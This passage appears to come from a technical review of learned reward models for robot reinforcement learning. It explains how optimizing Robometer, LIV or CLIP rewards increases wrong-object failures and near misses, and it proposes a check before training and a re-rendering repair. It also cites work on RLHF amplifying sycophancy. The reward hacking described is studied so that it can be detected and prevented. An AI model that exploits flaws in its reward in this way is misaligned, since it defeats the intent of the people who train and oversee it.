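A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing gives an expected score of 0.5.

Robometer had a high overall AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 rollouts, but it was little better than guessing at separating successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539. Its AUROC for separating successes from other failures was 0.914.

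The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Wrong-object failures made up 14.1% of all rollouts and other failures 68.7%, so wrong-object failures were 14.1/(14.1 + 68.7), or 17%, of the failures. This gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 (0.83 × 0.914). Something close to this happened in rollouts from the second starting policy and policies trained from it, where the overall AUROC was 0.813 even though wrong-object failures usually outscored successes (AUROC 0.372).

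Lee and colleagues, who developed RoboReward, found that more accurate reward models also trained better policies, and concluded that progress on their benchmark is a meaningful sign of real-world usefulness. The drawer results are consistent with a link between accuracy and success, since the success rate rose under both learned rewards. But they also show that a particular failure can become more common even when the reward model scores well on accuracy and the success rate rises.

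### Which outcomes become more common

A short calculation explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose that training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution of rollouts is from the old one. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, which is known as weak optimization. The best solution gives each rollout τ, with reward r(τ), a probability proportional to

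π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Every rollout keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is large, exp(r/β) is about 1 + r/β, and the share of rollouts with outcome c changes from p₀(c) to about

p₀(c) · [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all rollouts)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success. With the drawer's figures and β set to 2 as an example, the formula gives:

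| Outcome | Share before | Mean Robometer score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 63.9% |
| All rollouts | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

Wrong-object failures score slightly below successes but far above the overall mean of 0.32, which is low because most rollouts are other failures that score much lower. Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, replacing those other failures.

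*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers receive a higher mean reward than answers that correct the user.

The formula also leaves out new behaviour that can emerge during training. The main drawer runs also limited the size of each update, which is not quite the same as a penalty for leaving the starting policy. To test the approximation, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting rollouts until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured changes, averaged over eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the formula got the direction right but underestimated the rise in wrong-object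 failures.

### The check before training

The rule depends only on the starting policy's rollouts, so it can serve as a test before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

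The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the rollouts, or a person can label them by watching the videos. On the physical robot, only ten of the starting policy's 120 trials were wrong-object failures, but their mean Robometer score was 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials. Ten examples are enough to show a gap that large, but detecting a small gap would take many more.

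Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine sets of training runs, and its prediction was right in all nine. The learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the ground-truth reward in all five sets that the check flagged, and in none of the other four. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The evidence is strong but narrow, because all nine sets come from one research group and two simulated tasks, and eight use some form of Robometer.

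### Choosing the right comparison

The result can depend on what "compete with" means in step 4. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of rollout, so the right comparison is the mean of all rollouts. Luo and colleagues' other task needed a different comparison.

In that task, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position and largely ignored its colour. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the robot usually still reached for the same place. When the robot stacks the decoy, it therefore does so instead of stacking the target.

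Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. With a near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so the check predicted that training would favour wrong stacks. Training on Robometer raised them from 20% to 69% of rollouts, while training on true success eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, the check predicted no problem, and training on Robometer reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero. The prediction also held in a third arrangement, where the policy trained with both a near-red and a blue decoy. Success rose to at least 84% in the swapped and third arrangements.

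A comparison with all rollouts would have given a false alarm for the swapped cubes. Stacks of the near-red decoy from that position averaged 0.52, well above the overall mean of 0.34, but they disappeared in training. To use the check properly, one therefore has to know something about what the policy would do if it didn't fail in a particular way. For a new task, this may be harder to find out than the scores.

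### Re-rendering as a repair

If a reward fails the check, gentler training won't fix the problem. In the drawer runs, wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training would only have slowed the increase. Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one also failed, because wrong-object failures then usually scored higher than successes.

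One repair that worked was to hide the movement of wrong objects from Robometer. After each rollout, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again. It then gives the new frames to Robometer with the original instruction. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position, so the robot seems to have achieved nothing.

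Re-rendering lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the ground-truth reward. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%. In the flagged stacking arrangement, there were no more wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

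Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced the policy's successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back and a list of the objects named in the instruction. A robot that trains in the real world has no such simulator. Poses are also a problem, because when a humanoid's hands touch instead of crossing, there is no wrongly moved object for the program to reset.

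### Strong optimization

Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Consider a humanoid that can already stand and is learning to cross its arms. Suppose that it falls in 70% of rollouts and collects a total CLIP reward of 27.0 each time. In 15% its hands only touch, for a reward of 30.1, and in 15% its arms cross, for 30.2. The exact formula gives these shares as the penalty weakens:

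| 1/β | Falls | Hands touch | Arms cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| 1 | 9% | 43% | 48% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

Although crossed arms score higher, touching hands first become much more common, and only strong optimization removes them. If the two rewards were swapped, the last two columns would swap too, and success would rise from 15% to 43% and then fall to 12%. A training run that stopped early would show success rising with either reward.

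Luo and colleagues saw success fall in this way when they froze the drawer policy and trained only a small selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns, each of which makes the policy behave somewhat differently. In two runs with Robometer as the reward, the selector came to choose the highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, and successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

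### A reward close to CLIP

The same selector experiments included LIV, which is closer to CLIP than the other rewards in the study. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) made LIV by training a small CLIP model further on about 90,000 annotated video clips of people working in kitchens. This training teaches the model to track progress towards a goal, but the score is still the cosine similarity between an image and a sentence. Luo and colleagues applied LIV to the last frame of each rollout.

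On the stacking task with a blue decoy, all four LIV runs made the robot much worse. Their combined results, out of 256 rollouts, were:

| | Before training | Trained on LIV | Trained on true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red target stacked | 81 | 16 | 226 |
| Blue decoy stacked | 72 | 177 | 17 |
| Mean LIV cosine | −0.170 | −0.163 | −0.177 |

The policies that did the task best received the lowest scores. LIV's ranking was therefore at fault, and more training on the same reward would not have fixed the problem. The cosines in the table differ by only 0.014 in total, but that was enough to reverse what the robot learned.

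The cause is unclear. The decoy was plainly blue, and CLIP models usually recognize colours well. With a near-red decoy, the same four runs showed no clear change in wrong stacks.

LIV failed differently on the drawer task. In four of six runs, the score rose by about 0.022, but success did not reliably improve in any run and clearly fell in one. Wrong-object failures did not clearly increase, and they decreased in three runs. The robot raised its score without opening either drawer more often. A check of wrong-object failures alone could have passed this reward, so it makes sense to apply the same rule to successes. If successful rollouts score no higher on average than the rollouts they compete with, weak optimization gives the agent no incentive to succeed more often.

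Luo and colleagues also multiplied the LIV score by the output of a small classifier trained on 2,536 rollouts with labels from the simulator. On the stacking task with the blue decoy, the combination achieved 224 successes out of 256 and the classifier alone achieved 225, so LIV added nothing useful.

These results are the study's most direct evidence of how well a CLIP-like reward performs, but they come from a small model that scored only final frames. The selector could also choose among only 24 noise patterns for a frozen policy. A larger CLIP model that scores every frame might do better or worse.

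### Applying the check to a CLIP reward on a humanoid

The check's arithmetic works for any reward, including a CLIP reward for a pose. For a pose, the equivalent of a wrong-object failure is a near miss, such as touching hands instead of crossed arms. The score to compare is the rollout's total discounted reward, because the agent maximizes that total.

A policy that already keeps a humanoid standing would be a natural starting point. A programmer could first train it on the simulator's own reward, then run the check with the CLIP reward for crossed arms. The policy would need enough randomness to move the humanoid's arms into different positions, including some where they are almost crossed. *CriticHack* tested robot arms that handle objects, so the check's accuracy for body poses is unknown.

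Training from scratch is harder to check. Rocamonde and colleagues began with an untrained policy and collected 50,000 steps, or 500 rollouts, before learning started. A humanoid that moves at random soon falls over, so these rollouts may well contain no crossed arms or touching hands. In that case, there is no mean score to compare for these behaviours, so the check can't flag them. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in a behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its original share. If p is zero, the predicted change is also zero, but an agent that explores can still discover the behaviour later.

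The penalty also differs. Rocamonde and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that gives a bonus for randomness. This is mathematically equivalent to penalising the agent for moving away from a uniformly random policy, rather than from one that already has some skill. Over 10 million steps, the agent can move very far from a uniformly random policy, so the highest scores are likely to matter more than the means.

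One remedy is to repeat the check during training, treating each saved policy as the starting policy for the rest of the run. Rocamonde and colleagues saved a policy every 128,000 steps, or about 78 times in a run. To check every tenth one with 120 rollouts, someone would have to label about 840 short videos. A near miss that scores well would then show up while it was still uncommon, and the programmer could stop the run. This would also provide some of the independent monitoring that Rocamonde and colleagues recommend. They left how well CLIP rewards withstand optimization to future work.

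*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* trained game-playing agents on cosine similarity rewards from CLIP and a video version of it, after fine-tuning both models on recordings of expert play. On a MiniGrid task, two such rewards lowered the agents' score from 24.9 to 12.4 and 19.4, while a bonus for exploring raised it to 55.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. Giving the reward only once per instruction, and only above a high threshold, raised the lower MiniGrid score from 12.4 to 31.2. A one-time reward suits a step such as opening a door, but it would not encourage a humanoid to hold a pose.

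McKinney, Duan and colleagues show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can perform well for the policy that trained alongside it and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. CLIP doesn't change during the agent's training, but the programmer often adjusts the prompt, camera and colours until a run succeeds. Retraining from scratch with the final settings and new seeds would show whether the reward works in general or only worked in that run.
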